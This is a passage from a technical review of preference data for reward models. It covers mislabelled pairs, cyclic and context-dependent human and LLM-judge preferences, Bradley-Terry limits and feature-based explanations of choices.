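| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

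Combining people with language models improved on people alone by six points for objective pairs but only one point for subjective pairs, which would make sense if the tools mainly help to check facts. Adding similar examples helped with both kinds, perhaps because they show how earlier annotators weighed competing qualities. But the original labels came from a similar procedure, so the methods closest to it had an advantage.

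Some of the discarded pairs were mislabelled rather than ambiguous. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Truly undecidable pairs couldn't have produced this gain, because their labels would be just as random after being reversed. Most of the labels in the large final pool came from automatic methods, so the result doesn't show how often human annotators make mistakes.

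Removing ambiguous pairs raises the ceiling on the pairs that remain, but users may still make requests where people disagree about which answer is better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences. They also note that the benchmarks they used contain strong preference signals, so a model trained on clear pairs does well on them. Creative writing made up only 4.1% of the requests they categorised, compared with 73% for information seeking and coding, so the gains may not carry over to stories or other texts where people's tastes differ more.

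## Can a single score represent choices that go in circles?

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle, and neither can any other single score, as long as a higher score means that people usually prefer the output. If people usually prefer report A to report B, B to C, and C to A, all three differences in score would have to be positive, but they always add up to zero:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

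Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that if a set of outputs has no cycles and no exact ties, some score picks the majority's choice in every pair. They also proved that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every group of three outputs is enough to tell whether there are any cycles.

Getting the percentages right is harder than getting the winners right. A condition called strong stochastic transitivity applies to the percentages. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two shares:

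$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

Bradley-Terry satisfies this condition, as does any other model in which people compare fixed scores plus independent random noise of the same kind for every output.

Choices can violate the condition without forming a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two readers rank three reports A, B, C, and three readers rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it is the majority's favourite. Since most readers prefer C to A and all of them prefer A to B, strong stochastic transitivity would require all of them to prefer C to B, but only 60% do. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices puts A first, because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins six. A different score could put C first, but no score could reproduce all three percentages under any of these noise models.

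### Two routes to a cycle

Suppose three reports have these ratings, where 3 is best:

| Report | Accuracy | Coverage | Readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

One reader compares the reports two at a time and picks whichever is better on more qualities. Report A beats B on coverage and readability, B beats C on accuracy and coverage, and C beats A on accuracy and readability. The choices go in a circle even though the reader makes no mistakes and would choose the same way next week, because the reader counts wins and ignores their size. Someone who added up the ratings would find all three reports equal, with six points each. Giving the qualities unequal importance doesn't remove the cycle unless one quality outweighs the other two combined, in which case that quality alone decides every comparison.

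Three readers judging the reports in the same table produce a cycle as a group, even though each one is consistent. One cares only about accuracy and ranks the reports B, C, A. Another cares only about coverage and ranks them A, B, C. The third cares only about readability and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices gives the reports equal scores, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of the readers prefer the same report in each pair.

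Both cycles depend on the reports being about equally good overall. If report A gained one point on every quality, the reader who counts qualities would prefer it to both B and C.

### Do people choose in circles?

Voters who are each consistent can produce an inconsistent group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet described it mathematically in 1785, and cycles among majorities are now named after him.

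The mathematician Kenneth May tested both routes in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954). He asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, with the qualities arranged much as in the table above. The majorities formed a cycle, by 39 votes to 23, 57 to 5, and 33 to 29. Seventeen students (27%) also chose in a circle individually, all in the direction that counting qualities predicts. Random choices would produce about as many circles, but about half would run the other way.

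Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) found a different mechanism. He offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize fell slightly and the chance of winning rose slightly at each step. Some people ignored the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and took the bigger prize. But they took the safer gamble when choosing between the two ends of the series, where the difference in probability was too large to ignore. Readers of long reports might also choose in circles if they overlook small differences in accuracy but notice large ones. However, Tversky selected participants who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, so his results don't show how common it is.

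Later researchers doubted that such choices show cyclic preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They found that many of the results fit people who have a consistent ranking at any given moment but whose ranking changes over time. Over many choices, someone who held each of the three readers' rankings above a third of the time would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each.

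The person is more rational under this explanation, but a single score still can't represent the choices a reward model learns from, because they still form a cycle. Shifting between rankings can only produce a cycle of limited strength. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three winning shares can't add up to more than 200%. If each report in a cycle beat the next 80% of the time, the shares would add up to 240%, so shifting between rankings couldn't explain the cycle, but counting qualities could.

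Random error can also produce circles when someone chooses only once per pair. Suppose a person follows Bradley-Terry exactly and three reports have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The chance that the person's three choices form a circle is

$$2 \times 0.73 \times 0.73 \times 0.12 \approx 0.13$$

so 13% of such triples would look cyclic even though a single score is exactly right. With gaps of two points the figure is about 3%, and with equal scores it is 25%. To show that a cycle is real, a study has to repeat the comparisons.

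No published study seems to have measured how often people's choices among long texts go in circles. The usual ways of collecting preferences can't detect such cycles. InstructGPT's annotators ranked outputs, and the experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues awarded medals to three reports at a time. A ranking can't contain a cycle. Lv and colleagues compared only two reports per question, which is too few to form one. At 12.5 minutes per comparison, having one expert compare all three pairs in each of 300 triples of reports would take about 190 hours. Repeating the comparisons to distinguish real cycles from mistakes would take several times as long.

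### Are cycles inevitable when there are many responses?

Liu and colleagues also proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They consider a panel of at least three annotators, each of whom has a strict ranking of all $n$ responses to a request. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance that the panel's majority votes contain a cycle is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

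where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and in 12 of these the majority's preferences form a cycle. If all 216 are equally likely, any given triple of responses has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic. If 300 responses are divided into 100 separate triples, the chance that none of them is cyclic is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%. The chance of avoiding every cycle is lower still, because 300 responses contain nearly 4.5 million triples.

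Real texts often differ in quality, and a second version of the theorem allows for this. Each response has a weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down by repeatedly choosing among those that remain, with probabilities proportional to their weights. As more responses are added, cycles still become almost certain if all the weights stay within fixed limits, because many responses will then be close in quality.

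But cycles are much rarer among responses that differ clearly. For a panel of three, the chance that a particular triple is cyclic falls quickly as the gaps between scores grow (here the score is the logarithm of the weight, as in Bradley-Terry):

| Gap between neighbouring scores | Chance that the panel's majorities form a cycle |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.03% |

Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees at least one cycle somewhere among a great many responses. A score could still rank nearly every pair correctly, so the theorem is too weak to support their conclusion that "human preferences cannot be accurately captured by a reward model with high probability."

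The cycles in the second version also come from the small size of the panel. Under its assumptions, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are their weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula. The preferences of the whole population therefore follow a single score exactly, and a panel of three produces cycles only because three people are a noisy sample. A developer who trained on enough individual labels would recover the right score.

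Lasting cycles occur only when people's rankings differ in a particular pattern, as with the three readers who each care about one quality. To estimate how common this pattern is, Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% produced a cycle. Real readers may produce fewer cycles, because most presumably prefer an accurate, complete and readable report to one that is none of these.

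### How often do LLM judges choose in circles?

LLM judges can easily compare every pair of answers, so researchers have measured directly how often their choices go in circles. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on multi-sentence answers to questions that need an explanation. GPT-4o chose in a circle in 4.7% of triples, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. These rates can't be compared with human ones from the same dataset, because most of its human choices come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more votes, and vote totals can't go in a circle.

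If a judge tossed a coin for each pair, 25% of triples would be cyclic, because two of the eight possible outcomes form a circle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLMs Rank?* that the highest possible share also approaches 25% as the number of items grows, so on a large set a coin-tossing judge is about as cyclic as a judge can be. The right chance rate for the three judges may be higher, however, because Jahan and colleagues class a triple as untestable if one answer wins the first two comparisons, since the third then can't complete a circle. Without such triples, coin tosses would produce circles at least a third of the time. All three judges are therefore much more consistent than chance.

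Some of the judges' circular choices may come from the order of the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer will choose in a circle if it sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, which had the most circular choices, each lost about two points.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, 67.96% "non-transitivity" for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. The figure is the share of responses that belong to a group containing a cycle. Suppose a judge ranks 14 responses perfectly, except that it prefers the last to the first. All 14 then belong to one cyclic group, so the figure is 100%, although only 12 of the 364 triples (3.3%) are cyclic and only one of the 91 pairs is out of order. *ELSPR* also counts a response as part of a cycle if the judge prefers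 A to B and B to C but can't decide between A and C.

A judge that rarely chooses in circles can still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge could shuffle the outputs at random and make every choice by the shuffled order. It would never choose in a circle, but its rankings from different runs would be unrelated. They recommend measuring both cycles and stability. When they had three language models prioritise homeless people for housing and emergency patients for treatment, Llama had the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. They also cite earlier research finding that LLM judges choose in circles more often when the items are close in quality, as one would expect from both random error and the worked example.

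Chawla and colleagues tested whether random error could explain the inconsistencies. They had seven language models compare every pair in sets of 50 items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which pedestrian a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model repeated the comparisons in both orders and with four different prompts. The researchers then estimated how far the results would fall short of strong stochastic transitivity if each model had a single noisy ordering, and compared this with the observed shortfall. They rejected the single ordering for nearly every combination of model and task, even after controlling for the prompt and the order of the items.

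The departures were mostly modest. In nearly all cases, they averaged 1 to 9 percentage points more than random error would produce, and they were almost zero for one model on city populations. The test also assumes that noise is the same for every item. If some items are harder to judge than others, a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity even though it has a single score for each item.

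A mixture of several orderings usually predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ordering, and sometimes much better. But the orderings don't necessarily represent different values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet one model ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in some of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. An LLM judge of long reports could similarly go in circles because of a detection problem, confusion about which reports are accurate.

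They also fitted the mixture to human votes on the pedestrian dilemmas and found three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest protects children and pregnant women, while the second protects doctors, executives and people crossing legally. They don't report whether the human votes violate transitivity. People can have quite different orderings without producing cycles, because if more than half of voters consistently follow one ordering, it wins every majority vote. The dilemmas describe each pedestrian in a few words, so they provide little evidence about preferences over long texts.

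### Models that can represent a cycle

A model can represent cycles if it directly predicts which output in each pair people prefer, without giving each output a score. This requires more computation. Scoring 16 reports takes 16 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 120, each of which involves two reports.

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a pairwise predictor of this kind. It trains a language model so that people prefer its outputs as often as possible to those of the strongest opponent. For the cycle among three readers, the best strategy is to write each report a third of the time. A model that always wrote A would lose to one that always wrote C, since two thirds of readers prefer C. The random mixture wins half the time against any opponent.

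Liu and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, the solution to Nash learning is a single output exactly when some output beats every other by majority vote. A cycle among mediocre reports therefore makes no difference if one report beats all the others. If the best reports form a cycle, Nash learning chooses at random among several of them, whereas fully optimising against a reward model would produce only one. But each user still receives one report, and a user who cares only about accuracy gains nothing from the random choice.

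An approach that takes less computation gives each output a short list of numbers, called a vector. In the simplest version, each output is a position on a clock face, and the preference between two outputs depends on the clockwise angle from one to the other. Suppose A is at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, so they are 120 degrees apart. If the preference score is the sine of the angle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. These models are called skew-symmetric because swapping the two outputs reverses the sign of the score.

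Such models can struggle with ordinary differences in quality. On this clock face, no fourth report can beat all three others, because its scores against them always add up to zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proved that the problem persists for more complicated cycles, however many numbers each vector contains. Their solution is to add an ordinary score back in:

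$$s(A, B) = (r_A - r_B) + c(A, B)$$

The first part is the difference in ordinary scores, and $c(A, B)$ is the skew-symmetric part. If all three reports have the same ordinary score, the skew-symmetric part alone determines every comparison, and the preferences form a cycle. If C's ordinary score rises by two points, C beats both of the others and the cycle disappears.

Huang and colleagues used ratings of chatbot answers to construct cycles of three answers, plus a fourth answer that beat all three. The combined model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a purely skew-symmetric model. This confirms that the combined model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that human preferences contain them, because the researchers constructed the cycles themselves.

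The combined model improved only slightly on an ordinary benchmark. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick the best of several responses, the version based on Gemma-2B scored 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the best skew-symmetric model. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for Bradley-Terry. Changing minor design features moved the Llama score between 70.0% and 71.3%, a wider range than the gain over Bradley-Terry, and the best variant lacked one of the features that Huang and colleagues recommend.

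The difference was larger when they used the preference models to train a chatbot. On a set of difficult requests, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% with Bradley-Terry. However, the full method also changed the training schedule, and a language model decided the winners. None of these tests used long-form outputs.

### What does a ranking get wrong?

Within a cyclic triple, any ranking gets at most two of the three pairs right. This gives a minimum cost for ignoring cycles. If a share $x$ of all triples is cyclic, every ranking contradicts at least one pair in each of them. Each pair belongs to the same number of triples, so the ranking must get at least

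$$\frac{x}{3}$$

of all pairs wrong. With three outputs per request, the best ranking gets exactly this share wrong. With more outputs, the share can be higher.

If people were as cyclic as the judges that Jahan and colleagues tested, the lowest error a single score could achieve would be between 1.6% and 5.1% of pairs. For comparison, the best model in the study by Lv and colleagues was about 19 points below the estimated ceiling for its labels. The loss is smaller if the cycles come from groups of readers who disagree. In the example of the three readers, the best ranking matches an individual reader's choice 55.6% of the time, and a predictor that can represent the cycle matches it 66.7% of the time. Over all triples, the loss is 11 points multiplied by the share of triples that are cyclic.

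An experiment by Yu and colleagues also suggests that cycles account for few of a judge's errors. They removed the comparisons that caused cycles, about a fifth of the training data, and trained a judge on the rest. The share of responses in cyclic groups fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6 points.

Cycles matter more when they involve the best outputs, because a language model trained on the score will produce those most often. Whichever of the three reports the model learns to produce, two thirds of readers would prefer the same one of the other two. Separate reward models for the three readers would avoid this, because an ordinary score can represent each reader's preferences.

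That wouldn't help with the single reader who counts qualities, but this reader's preferences are still simple. Three ratings for each report and a counting rule predict every choice, and the rule would work on reports the reader has never seen. To learn it, a developer would have to keep the three ratings separate until the comparison, because adding them up first would give the three reports the same total.

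## Does the same person's preference change with the context?

A doctor comparing two reports on a heart drug might prefer the one with full trial data when she is writing a treatment guideline, and the short, plain one when her father asks whether he should take the drug. Her choices are consistent, because what makes a report good depends on who will read it and why, so a score has to take both into account. But if she switches because the reports appear in the opposite order, or because she has just read a much worse report, the change gives no information about the quality of either one. The same is true if she switches because of the layout of the annotation screen, though a report's own headings do affect its quality because they are part of what the reader gets. An ordinary preference pair doesn't record any of this context, so a developer can't tell from the labels why the doctor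 switched.

### Preferences made on the spot

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while they are answering a question, especially when the decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Their answer then partly depends on how they are asked. He reviewed experimental evidence against economists' traditional assumption that people already have a ranking of the options and pick whichever comes highest.

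The evidence began with *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), in which Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and also to put a price on each. They later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. Yet of the players who chose the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the riskier one.

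This is probably because a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough. When they choose, they have no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

In a later experiment that Slovic describes, 90% of reversals came from the change of question. Only 10% came from cyclic preferences, even though a reversal looks like a cycle. A model that can represent cycles would therefore not explain most reversals.

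Repeating a question doesn't always reveal that a preference depends on how it is asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times. But when bidding on the bets separately, he had bid 400 points for the safer one each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the other. Repeating only the choice or only the bidding would have made his preference look reliable.

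The format can also change how much each quality counts. In another experiment from the same review, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose the one that saved more lives. People seem to rely on the most important quality when they choose, but weigh the qualities against each other when they have to produce a figure. If the same happens with reports, annotators who compare two reports will give more weight to the quality they consider most important than annotators who score each report separately.

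### The other options

Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context* (1992), studied how the available alternatives affect a choice. When people chose between a cheap Emerson microwave and a better Panasonic, both at 35% off, 43% took the Panasonic. In a second group, which was also offered a larger Panasonic at only 10% off, 60% took the first Panasonic. If each oven had a fixed score plus random noise, adding a third oven couldn't increase the first Panasonic's share. With 60 people in each group, the increase is only just statistically significant, but earlier researchers had found the same effect with other goods.

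Annotators who rank several outputs at once, as they did for InstructGPT, could be open to this effect. Annotators who see only two outputs have no third option to influence them, but the pairs they judged earlier might. Simonson and Tversky also tested the effect of earlier choices, using gifts that combined cash and coupons. People first made three choices in which each extra coupon cost them either $5 or $15 in cash. Everyone then chose between the same gifts, at $10 per coupon. Of those who had seen $5 coupons, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen $15 coupons. Similarly, an annotator who has just read several badly sourced reports may be more forgiving of the next one.

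These effects are probably smaller for most preference pairs. The two casino bets were worth exactly the same, and the two microwaves were almost equally popular, so a small push could change the choice. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shift while they reach a decision, but that the shifts fade within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. That suggests a more stable preference underneath. Economists also eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but annotators usually judge a pair once and lose nothing by being inconsistent.

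### Does this happen with texts?

The closest evidence comes from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched a dataset of chatbot replies for pairs of identical or nearly identical items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. In 20% of the 683 pairs, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

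Ghafouri and colleagues think a routine greeting gives people little reason for a preference, so the ratings carry no information. They think the neutral answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating may depend on which impression comes to mind first. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly the same text, they attributed 57% to the first explanation and 32% to the second. These percentages depend on how the researchers read each text.

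In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

All of these texts were short. The experiments on choice sets used consumer goods, and those on reversals used options such as gambles and public programmes, so we can only infer that their results apply to long-form outputs. The inference is reasonable, because judging a long report on an unfamiliar subject is the kind of decision for which Slovic expected people to construct preferences.

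Language models' preferences also change with context, so using them as judges doesn't remove the problem. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that adding an inferior candidate could change which of two others a model preferred, though the effect depended on how the extra candidate was inferior. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt mentioned pleasure rather than practical use. Wu found that when the user called the answer an LLM judge had rejected much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time.

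### How much does it help to state the context?

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tried to make the relevant context explicit. They started from the premise that most annotators' preferences hold only in some circumstances. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

One dataset has more than 20,000 examples in which the context alone decides which answer is better. GPT-4 Turbo generated them from requests without a single correct answer. For each request, it wrote two reasonable criteria, two good answers, each better by a different criterion, and a realistic scenario to go with each criterion. It then filtered out examples that failed its own checks. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the answer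 about vitamins and history, while a student entering a business competition should prefer the one about sales.

Without the context, no model can do better than chance on these pairs. The table shows how often each judge picked the intended answer once it had the context.

| Judge | No context | With the criterion | With the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| A 7-billion-parameter model trained on similar examples | 51% | 99% | 96% |
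| People (100 examples) | – | 97% | 95% |

The scenario is harder for GPT-4 Turbo because the model has to work out what the student needs, whereas the criterion almost describes the winning answer. These are best-case figures, because Pitis and colleagues kept the examples easy so that the labels would be reliable.

Gains on real preferences were much smaller. For 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 generated a likely context from the request and the two answers. With that context, the four models that had been most accurate without it improved by only 0.9 to 1.7 points. The trained model reached 91%, up from 77%, when GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, but the context could then reveal that choice.

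Pitis and colleagues also derived a bound that helps to explain the difference. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in score between two outputs and $\hat\Delta$ the model's estimate. If the true context is $c$ and the model guesses $\hat c$, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the context. The second is how much its estimate changes when it infers the wrong context. The made-up examples include the context, so only the first term matters. The real votes don't include a record of what the user wanted, and a better judge can't make up for that missing information.

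Models sometimes ignored the context they were given. When told that the user wanted bad answers, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still favoured the normally better answer 87% of the time on one benchmark, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 31% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may well follow such instructions better.

### Learning what one reader wants

A developer can also infer the context from a reader's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues tested this on five invented users, with GPT-4 Turbo making their choices. The trained model predicted these choices 53% of the time with no information about the user, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, and 76% with a profile inferred from 32. It reached 80% when given the actual profile used to generate the choices.

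*FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied real people and much longer texts. Its system writes a report section by section and can produce three drafts of each section: a quick sketch, a version checked with one round of searching, and a fully researched version. It tries to predict when a better draft is worth the wait. 100 people rated all three drafts of every section from 1 to 5, usually for five reports each. Their agreement was modest (alpha = 0.43).

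A language model then summarised each person's tastes from their ratings and written reasons, and used this profile to predict their favourite drafts in a report whose ratings were left out of the profile. GPT-5-mini was right 65% of the time and GPT-5.1 68%, compared with 41% for a majority baseline that ignored the profile. Adding the person's familiarity with the topic to GPT-5-mini's input made almost no difference.

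Some of the improvement of 24 to 27 points may come from the language models identifying drafts that most people would like, rather than from the profile. The models also read the drafts, and Jiang, Ramos and colleagues don't compare them with the same models reading the drafts without a profile.

The ratings may also reflect skimming. A typical report in the project had 17 sections, and the three drafts of a section came to about 1,900 tokens. Reading every draft of five such reports would take more than eight hours at 240 words a minute, but the survey took about 90 minutes. If people skimmed, a profile could predict their ratings well by capturing what they notice at a glance.

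Another part of the study found much less benefit from personalisation. The researchers automatically scored each draft on coherence, engagingness, organisation, informativeness and factual accuracy, and learned each person's weights for these scores from the topics they had already rated. Selecting drafts with these weights instead of equal weights improved the selected draft's rating by 0.042 points on the five-point scale. Even weights fitted to all of a person's ratings, including the ones used for testing, improved it by only 0.119. The weights may differ little between people, or the five scores may not measure what people care about. A weighted sum of the scores had a correlation of just 0.58 with people's combined ratings.

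The study's most optimistic result is that the system needed only about five rounds of feedback to learn a simulated user's preferences. Each of the ten simulated users had fixed weights on the same five scores, and by the earlier arithmetic, so few weights should be quick to learn. The result shows that the method works if people's preferences have this form, but the small gain for real users is a reason to doubt that they do.

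### Comparing two outputs or scoring each alone

The experiments on gambles suggest that annotators might reach a different verdict when they compare two texts than when they score each one alone. The most detailed test on texts used LLM judges rather than people. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the verdict about 35% of the time when the judges compared the answers, and 9% of the time when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

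In a separate test, both answers followed the formatting instructions perfectly and differed only in style. The judges were supposed to consider only the instructions, so they should have called a tie. They did so in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but when they scored the answers separately, they gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. Putting two answers side by side apparently draws attention to any difference between them, even an irrelevant one.

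Separate scores aren't necessarily better, though. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never reverse a verdict, but its scores wouldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can miss subtle differences and that raters may use the scale differently.

Some evidence suggests that people behave in a similar way. Tripathi and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that human annotators' ratings and rankings can imply different preferences. Research on consumer decisions has also found that context affects people's choices more than it affects the prices they are willing to pay (*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which studied preferences over sequences of actions, concluded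 that feedback reflects the interface as well as what people want.

The format matters because most users see only one report. Comparing two reports makes it easier to notice that one left something out, which is useful if the omission would hurt the user later. But it can also make annotators care about a difference in tone that no user would have noticed.

### When is there still something to learn?

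Relevant context adds inputs to the score, but the number of extra comparisons needed can be manageable. Suppose ten known qualities matter, and five recorded facts about the reader and the purpose can each change the weight of every quality. The score then has 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 weights. By the earlier arithmetic, learning them would take about 6,000 comparisons of 3,000-word reports, or 2,500 hours of reading, compared with 1,000 comparisons for the ten weights without context. Learning ten separate weights from scratch for every reader would take 1,000 comparisons each. No reader will provide that many, so personalised models have to start from what readers have in common.

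Effects of the choice set can be learnable too. *Context-Dependent Preferences*, a 1993 paper by Tversky and Simonson, describes them with a formula in which earlier options change the weights on each attribute and the current alternatives add a separate term. A model given both sets of options could learn to predict these effects. But a developer wants a score that depends only on the report, regardless of what the annotator read beforehand. If the pairs are shown in random order, much of the effect of earlier reading averages out as noise.

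When every annotator gets the same question format, its effect on their answers doesn't average out. The student with the two bets predictably chose one but bid more for the other, so collecting more choices or more bids would only confirm the contradiction. The developer has to decide which question matters, perhaps by testing which format better predicts whether readers are still satisfied after using the report.

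Developers could find out which situation they are in by having the same annotators judge the same reports again, sometimes under the same conditions and sometimes with a different purpose or format. If an annotator's answers are stable until the purpose changes, the purpose is a missing input. If they change only with the format, the developer has to choose a format. If they change even when nothing else does, the annotator has at most a weak preference between those two reports. Judging 100 pairs of 3,000-word reports twice in each of two formats would take one annotator about 170 hours at 25 minutes per judgment.

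Training a reward model on pairs for which people have no preference may do harm, because the model can still learn something from them. Wu reversed half the labels in a training set at random, which left no preference to learn, and the resulting model still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score.

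## Can a few qualities account for what people prefer?

If preferences are compact, a short list of qualities should predict people's choices nearly as well as a large reward model that can use anything in the text. Researchers can test this by fitting both to the same labels. Comparing the two with each other is fairer than comparing either with 100%, because no predictor could reach 100% on labels that people disagree about. By this test, preferences over chatbot answers and forum posts look fairly compact. How much we can infer about reports from this depends on which qualities are on the list and why a short list works.

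### Thirty-two features per dataset

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for qualities in seven preference datasets without choosing them in advance. A language model first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of answers, they then subtract one embedding from the other to represent how the answers differ.

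People can't interpret those numbers, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs the difference from a few features. It has 32 features for each dataset, and on average only four are nonzero for any one pair. This restriction makes each feature more likely to match a recognisable difference, such as one answer using emojis.

A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the two answers differ. To check the description, another language model reads 300 more pairs and marks which answer fits it better. The researchers keep a feature only if these marks correlate with the feature's values, and about 20 of the 32 pass in a typical dataset.

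Finally, they estimate how much each feature affects people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, which is positive if A has more of the quality and negative if B does. The difference in word count is $\ell$. Including it stops a feature from getting credit just because people like longer answers. The weights $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ and the constant $\alpha$ come from the data. On Chatbot Arena, for example, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, while headings, lists and bold text raise it by 19.

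To see how much the features capture together, Movva and colleagues compared them with the full embedding and a fine-tuned reward model with 3 billion parameters. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor gives response A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the table, PRISM is a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects with about 1,500 people from 75 countries, and Community Alignment is a similar set from 15,000 people in five countries.

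| Dataset | Features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

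The average share is 67%, which is a lot for 32 features. Across the datasets, using 128 features didn't improve prediction, although it raised the number of distinct qualities found in Community Alignment from 24 to 72.

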